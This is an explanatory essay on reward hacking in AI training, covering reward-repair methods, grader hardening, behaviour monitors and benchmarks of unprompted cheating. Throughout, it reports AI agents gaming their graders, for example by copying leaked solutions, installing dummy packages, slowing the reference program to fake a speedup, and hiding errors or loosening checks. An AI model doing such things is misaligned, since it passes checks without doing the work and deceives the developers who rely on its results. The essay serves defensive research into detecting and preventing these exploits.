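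Neth suggests a less demanding approach, which requires people to know only whether things are getting better or worse. They stop optimising the proxy when true utility starts to fall, then look for a better one. This would halt the recommender soon after its peak of 20. It cannot guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, since the first steps might already do harm. People may also notice the harm late or blame the wrong cause. Still, a rough judgement of direction is much easier to obtain than a full set of sensitivities, and engineers who rewrite a reward after seeing what a system did usually have something closer to a rough judgement.

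### Why naming everything is not enough

An objective can fail even after designers have revised it to include everything they care about. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows this for proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade one attribute against another at the wrong rate.

Their theorem applies when the set of feasible states is bounded. It concerns the frontier, the states where no attribute can rise without another falling. There is a proxy of this kind whose full optimisation drives true utility to η or below if and only if some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less. In their example, the objective of a restaurant's AI system includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. One possible weighting leads the system to serve as many meals as it can and sacrifice satisfaction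 completely.

The recommender example shows how much the size of the error matters. The proxy in the table below includes all four attributes but gives too much weight to advertising revenue.

| Proxy | Final level of A | Final level of B, C and D (each) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C + D | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2A + B + C + D | 7.56 | 3.78 | 18.9 |
| 3A + B + C + D | 8.66 | 2.89 | 17.3 |
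| 10A + B + C + D | 9.85 | 0.99 | 12.8 |

Doubling the weight on revenue still leaves users better off than at the starting point, where utility was 17.6, but tripling it leaves them slightly worse off. Using ten times the correct weight is worse for them than ignoring diversity and well-being, which gave a utility of 14.1. The worst state on the frontier puts the whole budget into one attribute and has a utility of 10. Under full optimisation, no proxy that rises with all four attributes can produce a utility below 10, so including every attribute in the proxy offers some protection.

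Small errors can be more serious when a task has several steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a large reward for the final goal and a small one for an intermediate step. In its example, reaching the goal commits the system to a long period with little reward. Staying at the intermediate step earns an average of one-twentieth of the goal's reward, but it is still the better strategy under this proxy, so the system never pursues the goal. The boat in Coast Runners had a similar incentive to keep hitting green blocks instead of finishing the race.

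A proxy can also agree with people's values almost everywhere and still fail. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. The AI system's values match the operators' in three of them, but it gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. They prove more generally that, in continuous worlds, some proxy leads to the worst possible outcome however small and rare its permitted disagreements with the true values are. To build such a proxy, they add a very narrow spike to the true values at the worst state. They acknowledge that this is not a natural objective for a system to learn, and that they have not shown how likely such proxies are.

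### From the theorems to real training

The same caution applies to most of these results. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to produce hacking. A real learner tries only some of the possible policies, so it would never encounter many of the harmful changes in the theorems. Their definition even counts cases that no one would worry about, such as a dishwashing robot that could have earned less reward by solving climate change. They cite Pan and colleagues (2022), who wrote faulty rewards for nine settings and found that training led to hacking in five.

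However, the limits on a learner's search can shift. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running task in which better optimisation produced a cartwheeling motion. The motion beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) similarly points out that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in a proxy.

The yes-or-no definition of hackability also treats trivial and severe losses alike. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only losses above some threshold. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops this idea for a related problem, in which the reward is correct but the system plans with a faulty model of its environment. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and the model's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most 1%. If the system plans about 11 steps ahead or fewer, the model can never favour one policy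 by more than 1 point when the other is actually better by more than 1 point. The guarantee weakens as the system plans further ahead. A similar bound for faulty rewards would be much more informative to designers than knowing that nearly all proxies are hackable.

Limiting the optimisation is a more direct remedy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study its benefits in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They also argue that if a system is capable enough to find the best policy for a fixed objective, and that objective rewards outcomes regardless of how the system achieves them, making the objective safe would take an impractical amount of information. The designer would have to identify a huge number of safe outcomes, since any particular one is unlikely to be achievable.

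This conclusion depends heavily on how much the system can infer from what it has been told. The basic theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes with the same value, but still treats the groups as unrelated. Human values are surely more regular than that, since someone who objects to one city-wide blackout will object to others. Marklund and colleagues argue that the system would still need an enormous amount of information, but leave a fuller treatment of such inferences to later work.

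Their more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns a system that stays close to a baseline. It chooses a distribution over policies, P, to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P‖P₀)

Here P₀ is the baseline distribution, KL measures how far P departs from it, and λ sets the strength of the optimisation. When λ is small, the penalty for departing from the baseline outweighs the gain in proxy reward, and when λ is large, the proxy reward outweighs the penalty. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer can provide, some choice of proxy and λ gives a better result than the baseline. They assume only that the baseline policies, which look equally good in advance, may differ in quality.

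Language model developers often do something similar during reinforcement learning by penalising a model for moving too far from its pretrained version. Another method is early stopping, which ends training before the system has fully optimised the proxy. In the recommender example, stopping at any proxy score between 4 and 13.6 would leave users better off than at the start, so the timing would not have to be precise.

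Real training may be less forgiving. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed, while the proxy kept rising. Staying near a trusted policy also rules out good solutions that differ greatly from what the system already does. Developers cannot work out which λ to use from Goldilocks' Law, or from the proxy score, which rises both before and after the best stopping point. They need other evidence of how well the system is doing. *Alignment via Generalization* proposes training on some proxies and testing on others that the system has never seen. For the recommender, even an approximate survey of content diversity could show when the pursuit of revenue was starting to reduce diversity too much, provided the designers did not add the survey to the reward.

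## How is a specification refined round by round?

When engineers stop training because a system has started to do harm, they compare a sample of its behaviour with the intended goal, rewrite the part of the specification that allowed the difference, and repeat the process.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a traffic simulation that illustrates one round of refinement. A fleet of self-driving cars has to merge onto a highway among simulated human drivers. The designers want traffic to flow well, so they reward the vehicles' average speed. The trained cars block the on-ramp so that nobody else can join the highway and the traffic already on it can move at top speed. A designer who sees this can tell that the reward took too little account of the drivers waiting on the ramp, and could reward short commutes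 instead. The designer then has to train the cars with the new reward and inspect their behavior again.

### What can be rewritten

Finding the gap can be harder than closing it, because one symptom may have several causes. If an agent never passes a coding task, the task may simply be difficult, the bug report may be too vague, the environment may be broken, or the tests may reject correct solutions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes language-model judges that investigate such tasks to find the cause. The model's developers also look for nearly identical solutions that received different grades, a mismatch that suggests an unreliable grader.

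| Part of the specification | Example of a fault | Possible rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | The bug report relies on a discussion the agent cannot read | Add the missing requirement |
| Grader | The tests check a feature the bug report never mentions | Replace the tests |
| Rule about permitted means | The agent may download the published solution | Forbid the download or remove access |
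| Learned reward | A reward model gives high scores to answers people dislike | Collect new judgements and retrain the reward model |

Rewriting the wrong part of a specification can make the problem worse. For example, if the bug report leaves out a requirement, stricter tests will only fail more of the agents that followed the report correctly.

### Making instructions and tests agree

In the Qwen Team's coding tasks, the people who fixed the original bug often knew things that the written report left out. *The Verification Horizon* describes a quality judge that checks each task for this problem. The judge is a language model that can explore the project, run commands and read the tests. It checks whether the instruction explains the task well enough and whether the tests check what the instruction asks for.

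Some of the faulty instructions were only a few words long, and others referred to private Slack conversations. Some tests checked behaviour unrelated to the described task. The team compared the judge with human annotators using F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Given examples and the reference fix, the judge scored 91 on whether the instructions were clear and 81 on whether they agreed with the tests. Agreement is harder to assess because the judge has to work out from the code what the tests cover.

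Filtering out the faulty tasks improved reinforcement learning results on two coding benchmarks and made little difference on a third. The team also found that faulty tasks were much more common among tasks the model never solved. A developer who assumed that unsolved tasks were just hard might keep training on them even though their rewards were unreliable. Filtering avoids the work of rewriting each faulty task and makes sense when there are plenty of other tasks. A developer with few tasks covering an important kind of bug would have more reason to repair the faulty ones.

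### Updating the rules about permitted means

Even with good tests, an agent can find the answer elsewhere. During the training described in *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), agents found the reference solution in a project's version history or used pip, Python's package installer, to download the source code. The developers then restricted the agents to the problem statement and local information.

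The Qwen Team removed later changes from project histories and cut off network access where a task did not need it. It then reviewed its agents' behaviour during training to see which shortcuts remained. Agents searched the project history in 21% of attempts, but these attempts passed slightly less often than average. Only 4% of attempts retrieved a ready-made solution, and 72% of those passed, compared with 60% overall. These are only associations. For example, agents might search the history more often on difficult tasks, which would lower the pass rate even if searching sometimes helped.

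The team then added a behaviour monitor, which examines the full record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edited files. It checks the record against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the page that contains the original fix. Each entry specifies the evidence to look for, the information that might leak and how to respond, and a match leads to a penalty.

After each training interval, the team samples attempts by the latest version of the agent, giving priority to those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A reviewing model looks for shortcuts not yet listed in the rule about permitted means, and the team adds any that recur before training resumes.

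The table compares training with and without the monitor, averaged over three coding benchmarks.

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate (the sum of the first two rows) was lower with the monitor, so someone who looked only at test results would have chosen the model that took more shortcuts.

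However, the monitor that applied the penalties also determined which solutions counted as clean. Because training penalised only the listed behaviours, the model could raise its clean rate either by solving the problem properly or by finding an unlisted shortcut. The monitor may also have flagged some legitimate solutions, which would make the unmonitored model look worse than it was. The figures are good evidence that monitored behaviour changed, but they don't independently confirm that the clean solutions were honest. People could check this by reviewing a sample of those solutions or by using a detector that played no part in training.

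### Judging web pages by using them

Tests are less useful for web design, where a page can run without errors and still look bad or respond badly to clicks. The Qwen Team first tried a static judge, a language model that scores screenshots and source code against a rubric. The rubrics averaged about 26 items per page, covering matters such as function, content and layout.

This judge's ranking of eight models closely matched human rankings, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.91. But the judge agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual match-ups. Ties probably account for part of the disagreement, since without ties, guessing between two pages would be right half the time. The low agreement is a concern for training because reinforcement learning depends on the scores of individual pages.

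A static judge also cannot evaluate what happens when someone opens a menu or submits a form. Models trained on its scores learned to write longer and longer code, which raised the score without a matching improvement in the page.

The team's interactive judge uses the page before scoring it. A language model plans a list of actions, such as clicking, scrolling and filling in a form. A program carries them out in a live browser and records the results, and a second model scores the recording and source code against the rubric. Training with this judge as the reward produced better pages than training with the static one, and code length stayed stable. In a separate test, the team used the judge to choose the best of four generated pages for each task and trained a model on the chosen pages. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

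The planner chooses every action in advance. This uses fewer resources and is more stable than letting an agent decide as it goes, but the judge may miss a fault that appears only after an unexpected response. Qualities such as the smoothness of an animation are still hard to score. For other coding work, the Qwen Team also trains on users' reactions to its assistant.

Developers can revise a rubric during training as well as between runs. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that examines a model's answers for recurring faults, including signs of reward hacking such as flattery or needless refusals. It can rewrite a criterion that encourages a fault, raise the standard when the model meets it easily, or leave the rubric alone. Before each change, it searches a record of earlier answers and edits, which reduced back-and-forth changes to the rubric.

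A small language model trained this way answered 41.6% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 35.0% before training and 38.8% with the best alternative method. This suggests that the model learned something useful from the revised rubrics, but it does not measure how much reward hacking they prevented.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers can also change how a system interprets its reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a system should treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the setting she had in mind when she wrote it.

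In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests the reward on dirt and grass but never thinks about lava. Since there was no lava in the tests, a reward that penalised it would have produced the same behaviour. The robot should therefore treat the value of lava as unknown, even if its reward function assigns a number to it.

The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the setting they considered. It then works backwards using Bayes' rule:

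P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The first term on the right is high if following the written reward in that setting would have produced good results according to the possible true reward. The robot ends up with a range of plausible rewards and plans for the worst of them. In simulations, it entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally.

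The same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the robot's uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer, whose answers would refine the specification again rather than leaving the robot to interpret it only once.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask people for judgements directly. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, suits rewards that lead to very poor behaviour but still contain useful information about the goal. It keeps the designer's original reward and adds a correction, g, which a neural network learns:

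repaired reward = original reward + g

The correction starts at zero. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record attempts by that policy and by a reference policy, such as an earlier system or one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. Ask people to compare each attempt by the trained policy with each attempt by the reference policy.
4. Fit g to all the answers collected so far.

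Many corrections could fit the same answers, so the method favours small, targeted ones. When the original reward already ranks a pair correctly, the method favours leaving both scores unchanged. When the ranking is wrong, it could raise the better attempt's score or lower the worse one's. It favours the second option because designers often reward something too generously, as they did with the green blocks in Coast Runners. This bias weakens as the answers accumulate.

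The following example, adapted from the paper with new numbers, has a system choose one of four options. The reference policy always chooses C.

| Option | Original reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 9 |

The system first chooses A. People prefer C to A, so the method lowers A's reward below 5. The system then chooses B, which people prefer to C. The reward already ranks those two correctly, so the method makes no further change. This one correction has raised the true value from 1 to 6, above the reference policy's 4. But the system never tries D, the best option.

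The method's main guarantee has the same limit. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the best policy for the repaired reward is the same in two successive rounds, it performs at least as well as the reference policy by the true reward. By then, people have compared all of that policy's attempts with all of the reference policy's attempts, and the repaired reward is consistent with every comparison. Since the policy is optimal under the repaired reward, no reference attempt can be better by the true reward than any of the policy's own.

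The proof assumes that people make no mistakes and judge attempts by how much each attempt lost compared with optimal decisions. It also assumes that training finds the best policy for each repaired reward. Even under these assumptions, the theorem does not guarantee that the policy will stop changing or that it will be the best one available.

The researchers tested the method in four simulations.

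| Simulation | What the original reward encouraged | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | High average speed | Blocked the on-ramp |
| Pandemic | Good health and economic results, with no political cost for lockdowns | Kept strict lockdowns when infections were low |
| Diabetes treatment | Low financial cost | Saved money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Watering tomatoes | Tomatoes that looked watered | Went to a sprinkler that made them look watered |

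In all four, the repaired reward produced a policy that outperformed the reference policy. The method also matched or beat every alternative by the final round. After two rounds it was already well ahead, except in the traffic simulation, where learning a reward entirely from comparisons did as well.

An untrained reference policy worked about as well as a trained one. The original reward mattered more. When the researchers replaced it with a random one in the tomato simulation, the method did not reach near-optimal performance.

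### What each round costs

Each round used 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato simulations, 1,521 in the diabetes simulation and 6,241 in the pandemic simulation. Paying experts for so many judgements would have been too expensive, so a computer supplied the answers using the true reward, with some random error. Real experts might make more mistakes than the computer did. In the tomato simulation, the method coped with slightly noisier answers but did worse when the researchers doubled the noise setting. At that level, the simulated judge was right only 75% of the time on a pair it would otherwise have ranked correctly 90% of the time.

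Rules about which methods are allowed have a different drawback, which is that they can exclude legitimate work. For example, programmers often read the source code of packages they use, which is cheating only if the package contains the answer to the exercise. Removing the answer from the environment is less restrictive than banning downloads, but developers have to find every copy.

Specifications also tend to grow. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes five versions of the instructions for a language model that judges complete programs. The team measured how often the judge chose, from up to four programs, the one that did best on the original project's tests.

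| Version | Problem it addressed | Best program chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The judge read the code without running it | 57.9% |
| 2 | It missed programs that failed as a whole | 63.9% |
| 3 | It repaired programs or made excuses for them | 62.4% |
| 4 | It read too much irrelevant code | 67.4% |
| 5 | The team added more detailed rules and prohibitions | 59.6% |

Most of the changes helped, but the longest version lost most of that improvement. The team attributes this to the judge's limited ability to follow so many instructions and kept version 4. A more capable judge might handle more detail, so developers may need to review the instructions when they change the model.

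A rewrite can also create a new gap. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained a model to gain administrator access to Linux test systems and tried adding a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds. At the end of training, success on systems kept out of training was 75% with the bonus and 83% without it. Adding the bonus to another version of the reward also lowered success by 8 points. The bonus likely lowered success by encouraging the model to try familiar attacks before checking whether they suited the system. Success on the training systems stayed high, so the training results did not reveal the problem.

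Sometimes people disagree about the goal itself. The "true" reward in the pandemic simulation includes the political cost of lockdowns, which the original reward left out. A government minister might see the omission as a mistake, while a doctor might think political cost should not count. If each compared the same lockdown policies, the repaired reward would depend on whose comparisons the method used. More comparisons would not settle the disagreement, because someone has to decide whose judgement the system should follow. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a single true reward.

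### When do the rounds converge?

Refinement converges if each round leaves less to correct and the improvements survive further training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between pairs of answers and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. A language model then learns to score well on the reward model. During this training, its answers become less like the ones people judged, so the reward model's predictions become less reliable.

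The usual remedy is to collect judgements on the new answers, retrain the reward model and repeat. Wolf and colleagues did this for four rounds, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges so they could measure the true score. The gap between the predicted and true scores narrowed over the rounds. In the first round, heavy optimisation drove the true score below zero, but by the fourth the score stayed positive. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

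Training the reward model on judgements from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was also much more reliable than continuing from the previous round's version. A model that had over-optimised the reward was hard to recover, even with a better reward model.

This is encouraging, but the experiment used small models and a judge whose preferences never changed. The language model also stayed the same size, so the results do not show whether reward models could keep up as language models become more capable.

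Rounds are less likely to converge if designers examine only the states the current policy visits. In the tomato simulation, one method repaired the reward by comparing the policy's attempts only with one another. In most attempts the policy headed for the sprinkler, so the best attempts were those in which it watered a few tomatoes on the way. The method raised the reward for those tomatoes, and the policy never explored the other half of the grid. Comparing the policy's attempts with those of a reference policy helped because the reference policy visited other parts of the grid.

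With the Qwen Team's monitor, too, an unlisted shortcut can earn rewards until the reviewing model detects that it recurs. The agent may then find another, much as the models studied by Wu and Tang found a second way to rewrite the tests. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on updating objectives likewise holds only if each update comes before the system has moved too far. Developers can shorten the delay in finding shortcuts by attacking a rubric or environment before training.

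If reviewers find fewer new shortcuts each round, the specification may be improving, or the reviewers may have stopped recognising the shortcuts. A stricter test is to train new policies on the repaired reward for longer than before and measure their true performance. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this, the traffic policy still performed well and the pandemic policy improved. The diabetes policy eventually got worse, so they recommend training new policies for no longer than the policies used during the repair.

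## How do testers find exploits before the learner does?

When developers refine a specification round by round, they usually discover an exploit after a system has already used it. Testers can find exploits first by attacking the environment before training begins.

Testers attack an environment to find out whether cheating would earn reward there. If it would, engineers repair the task, the files or the grader. Tests of a finished model instead measure how often it cheats when it has the chance.

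Many benchmark tasks can be hacked. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, gave three leading models 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. They told the models to look for shortcuts but did not show them the grading code. The models hacked 323 of the tasks, or 16%. A language model judged which passing attempts were hacks, and the researchers found no false alarms when they checked the first 49 hacked environments by hand.

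One task asked for a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some agents installed empty software packages with the right names, some ran a dummy process, and others substituted a program that only printed the three resolutions. A check that blocked one of these tricks would have left the others available.

The share of hackable tasks is uncertain. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22% of 1,860 tasks were hackable. For Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, the two papers report 15% and 53%. Both count 3,632 hacks in total, so they probably use the same attacks and count the tasks differently.

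### Xiaomi's search before training

*MiMo-V2.6* describes how Xiaomi prepared reinforcement learning environments for two language models. Setting up a bug-fixing task can leave the answer in the environment, because engineers may build the project with the reference solution in place. Xiaomi therefore deleted build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches that might contain the solution. Like the Qwen Team, it also removed later project history and restricted network access. It kept the outside packages that each project depends on, because an honest agent could not rebuild the project without them.

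A hack agent then searched the cleaned environments. The engineers gave it examples of exploits from early experiments, such as recovering a solution from a cache or from a preinstalled copy of the project. It found many routes that nobody had seen during training and that the cleaning had missed. The engineers closed these routes and reran the agent, and it found more. They continued until it could not find a working exploit in any environment.

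Xiaomi also checked whether the tests were sound. A coding agent attempted each task four times. An auditing agent worked out what a correct solution required, judged each attempt and compared its verdict with the reward. The tests were probably too weak if the auditor rejected a solution that had passed, and probably too strict if it accepted one that had failed.

The model in training may still find exploits that the hack agent missed. Xiaomi therefore kept auditing attempts throughout training and used the results to tighten the environments further. On many of the coding tasks, a grading model also compared the attempts with each other. When it confirmed that a solution depended on a leaked or outside answer, it set the reward to zero. The logged share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both models.

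Xiaomi's grader both counted the hacks and determined the rewards, so the figure has the same weakness as the Qwen Team's clean rate and leaves out any hack the grader failed to confirm. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so 1% is still about 250 attempts per step.

Other audits found problems that cleaning could not have prevented, because they don't require a leaked answer. Models trained without the comparative grading increasingly hid errors, loosened checks and changed settings to suit the evaluation.

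### Keeping the grader out of reach

An agent that shares an environment with its grader may be able to tamper with the tests. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection, the company that developed Beam, ran the agent and the grader in the same environment in its early command-line tasks. This setup was generally vulnerable to reward hacking, so the company separated the agent from the grader. In its software tasks, Reflection transfers only the agent's code changes to the environment where the tests run.

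Separation cannot stop an agent from submitting a poor solution that happens to pass. Reflection therefore had another model check each passing software submission alongside the grading code, and gave no reward to those the model classified as hacks.

Reflection first put each of its command-line tasks through two checks. A script containing the reference solution had to earn the full reward five times in a row, and a script that did nothing had to earn zero five times in a row. For the tasks that passed, Reflection gave an adversarial agent a catalogue of known hacks and told it to get full marks with an inadequate solution. The company removed every task that the agent hacked, whereas Xiaomi repaired its environments and tested them again. Removal is quicker, but the model will get less practice at any useful kinds of work that are especially hard to grade.

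Reports, spreadsheets and presentations need a different kind of test, because a model grades them against a rubric. Reflection used two types of attacker on them. One had the rubric and looked for ways to earn credit without achieving the task's purpose. The other saw only what the model in training would see, and its attempts helped expose ambiguous instructions and missing information.

Two judges then examined the same finished files. One checked them against the rubric, and the other considered whether they met the underlying professional goal. For example, a budget might contain every section the rubric lists but be useless for planning. The first judge would pass it and the second would not, and from that disagreement the engineers would learn that the rubric needed work.

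Two judges can also miss the same problems, especially if they come from the same family of models. Reflection faced this risk when it generated new tasks, because the model that wrote them was related to the one that first reviewed them. It had models from a different family vote on the tasks, and only about 42% passed.

### Repairing a grader without rejecting honest work

A grader that fails every solution is impossible to hack, so a repaired grader must also pass honest solutions. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) proposes a release gate that requires two honest solutions to score 1 and a set of scripted cheats to score 0 before a task goes into use. The gate is easy to rerun after every change, but it covers only the cheats that someone has thought to script.

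Zhong and colleagues automated the search as well as the check. Their method uses three language models in a loop:

1. A hacker tries up to three times to earn the reward without doing the task.
2. A fixer changes the grader to reject the hack.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly, and the change stands only if the solver passes.

The loop ends when the hacker fails three times or after ten rounds. Replacing the solver caused a problem on KernelBench, a set of tasks about writing fast programs for graphics processors. To save money, the researchers used a fixed reference solution instead. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of loading code, and nobody noticed at first because the reference solution did not use it.

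Testers also let the hacker read the grading code, which the model in training would not normally see. One KernelBench grader calculated a program's speedup by dividing the reference program's running time by the new program's. A hacker that could read this formula slowed down the reference program and was credited with a speedup of almost 94,000 times. No hacker thought of this exploit in 49 attempts without access to the code. Reading the code can help a weaker model find exploits that a stronger one might discover later by trial and error.

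To test this, the researchers ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and then attacked the repaired graders with stronger models.

| Benchmark and attacker | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 without hints | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro told of known exploits | 62% | 0% |
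| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro told of known exploits | 50% | 39% |

The KernelBench tasks all use the same grading program, so a repair made for one task protects the rest. The final grader for the first task contained code from repairs made for 13 other tasks. Terminal Bench tasks have much less in common, and each needs its own tests. Most collections of training tasks are probably more like Terminal Bench, so its results are the better guide to them.

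Zeng and colleagues later obtained stronger results on Terminal Bench. They moved grading to a separate environment, then ran the loop with GPT-5.6-Luna. Each repair had to pass a review and still accept both known honest solutions and a new honest attempt. The table gives results for 102 tasks. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, made the attempts, and another model judged which were hacks.

| State of the tasks | Honest attempts that passed | Successful attacks, no hints | Successful attacks, told of known exploits | Successful attacks, shown the grading code |
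|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Grading separated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After the repair loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separation blocked most of the published exploits but made almost no difference against an attacker who could read the grading code. That attacker still succeeded in most attempts after all the repairs. The other two models tested this way succeeded in 49% and 40% of attempts.

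The researchers also tried collecting up to 15 successful attacks on each task and then repairing the grader once. With the usual checks on honest solutions, an attacker who could see the code still succeeded 83.3% of the time. Without those checks, the attacker's success rate fell to 72.5%, but only 83.0% of honest attempts passed. Repeated rounds of attack and repair stopped more attacks than either version, because each new search started from the repaired grader and could find exploits the last repair had missed.

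### What happens when nobody asks the model to cheat?

All these attackers had instructions to cheat, whereas a model in training receives an ordinary task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models took shortcuts without being told to. The models had to process data, investigate logs, speed up programs and reconstruct records from several files. Each task had an honest solution, and a grader outside the model's workspace recalculated the answers.

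The benchmark records correctness and cheating separately. In one case, an agent had to search a large log for certain records. It noticed an index left nearby for the grader and copied the answers from it. The answers were correct, but the attempt counted as an exploit.

Thaman identified hacks by applying fixed rules to the logs, then checked 50 flagged attempts by hand and agreed with 47 of the flags. A check of 50 unflagged attempts found no missed hacks. The rules could still miss a new kind of exploit.

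The results give developers a reason to test before reinforcement learning begins. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining. V3 then learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of attempts and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and the gap was large in all four kinds of task. All their training after pretraining differed, so the comparison cannot show that reinforcement learning alone caused the difference. It is consistent with *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, which found more gaming after reinforcement learning in four pairs of models.

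Thaman then hardened the environments by restricting which files the agent could read, protecting the files used for grading, checking the output more strictly, verifying each step and varying the intermediate results.

| Environment | Attempts with an exploit | Tasks solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.5% | 83.2% |
| Hardened | 0.8% | 82.8% |

The exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, and the small drop in correct solutions could easily be due to chance. Protecting the grading process was the most effective single measure, reducing exploits by 41.5%, while restricting file access reduced them by 36.9%. None of these measures is technically difficult, and Thaman modelled the original environments on common practice in public benchmarks, which suggests that many developers could get a similar benefit with little effort. However, Thaman tested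 finished models and did not train any in the hardened environments.

### When the grader is itself a model

The weak points of a learned reward model are answers that it scores highly but people would dislike. In adversarial training, developers search for such answers, often by training a second model to produce them. They label the answers as bad, add them to the reward model's training data and retrain the reward model. The method depends on correct labels, because an unusual answer with a high score may be a good one.

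Rubrics are easier to repair, since people can read the criteria and change them one at a time. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a system that attacks a rubric before any model trains on it. An answer's reward is the fraction of criteria it meets. In the paper's simplest example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks.

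An attacking model writes an answer like this one and points out its defect. The attack succeeds if the answer meets every criterion and a separate quality judge agrees that the defect is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. RubricArmor accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model confirms that the other valid criteria remain. If the new rubric had two criteria, one for the name and one for the location, the Paris answer's reward would fall from 1 to 0.5.

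The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops earlier if three in a row produce no accepted change. Yang and colleagues measured the result by how often the rubric scored the better of two answers higher, counting ties as half.

| How the rubric was made | Average accuracy on nine test sets |
|---|---|
| Written directly by a language model | 70.11% |
| Revised after a model described possible defects | 71.69% |
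| Revised using answers without deliberate defects | 72.80% |
| Best alternative method | 73.97% |
| RubricArmor | 77.09% |

In RubricArmor, asking a model to criticise its own rubric helped only a little. Writing a bad answer that got full marks helped more, which gave the repair model a specific flaw to fix. The rubrics hardly grew, going from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on one group of tests, so RubricArmor avoided the problem the Qwen Team had when its instructions became too long.

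Yang and colleagues then used the rubrics to train three small models. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. In the other two, a rival method had slightly better raw scores but did worse after adjustments for length and formatting, two common ways to impress a judge without improving an answer. This is only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the experiment measured answer quality and did not count exploits. The quality judge can also be wrong, and its mistakes would end up in the repaired rubric.

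### What a search can miss

Zeng and colleagues found that, after repairs, 201 of the 295 tasks that Opus 5 had previously hacked resisted three further attempts. Three attempts is a fairly weak test. A task that an attacker could hack one time in five would still survive three independent attempts about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). In Xiaomi's training, the model made 16 attempts at each task in a batch. At the same success rate, the chance of at least one hack would be 97%.

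A learner that nobody has told to cheat will probably exploit the task at a much lower rate at first than a model told to do so. But one success can be enough for training to begin strengthening the behaviour, and the learner may return to the same task later. Testers therefore need to make about as many attempts as the learner will, using an attacker at least as capable as the learner will be at the end of training. Access to the grading code can partly make up for fewer attempts or a less capable attacker.

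Experience with known exploits is not enough to prepare a tester to find new ones. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained two open models on examples of exploits, then told them to look for 13 new types. Each found about 35%. The models were fairly small, and a stronger tester would probably find more.

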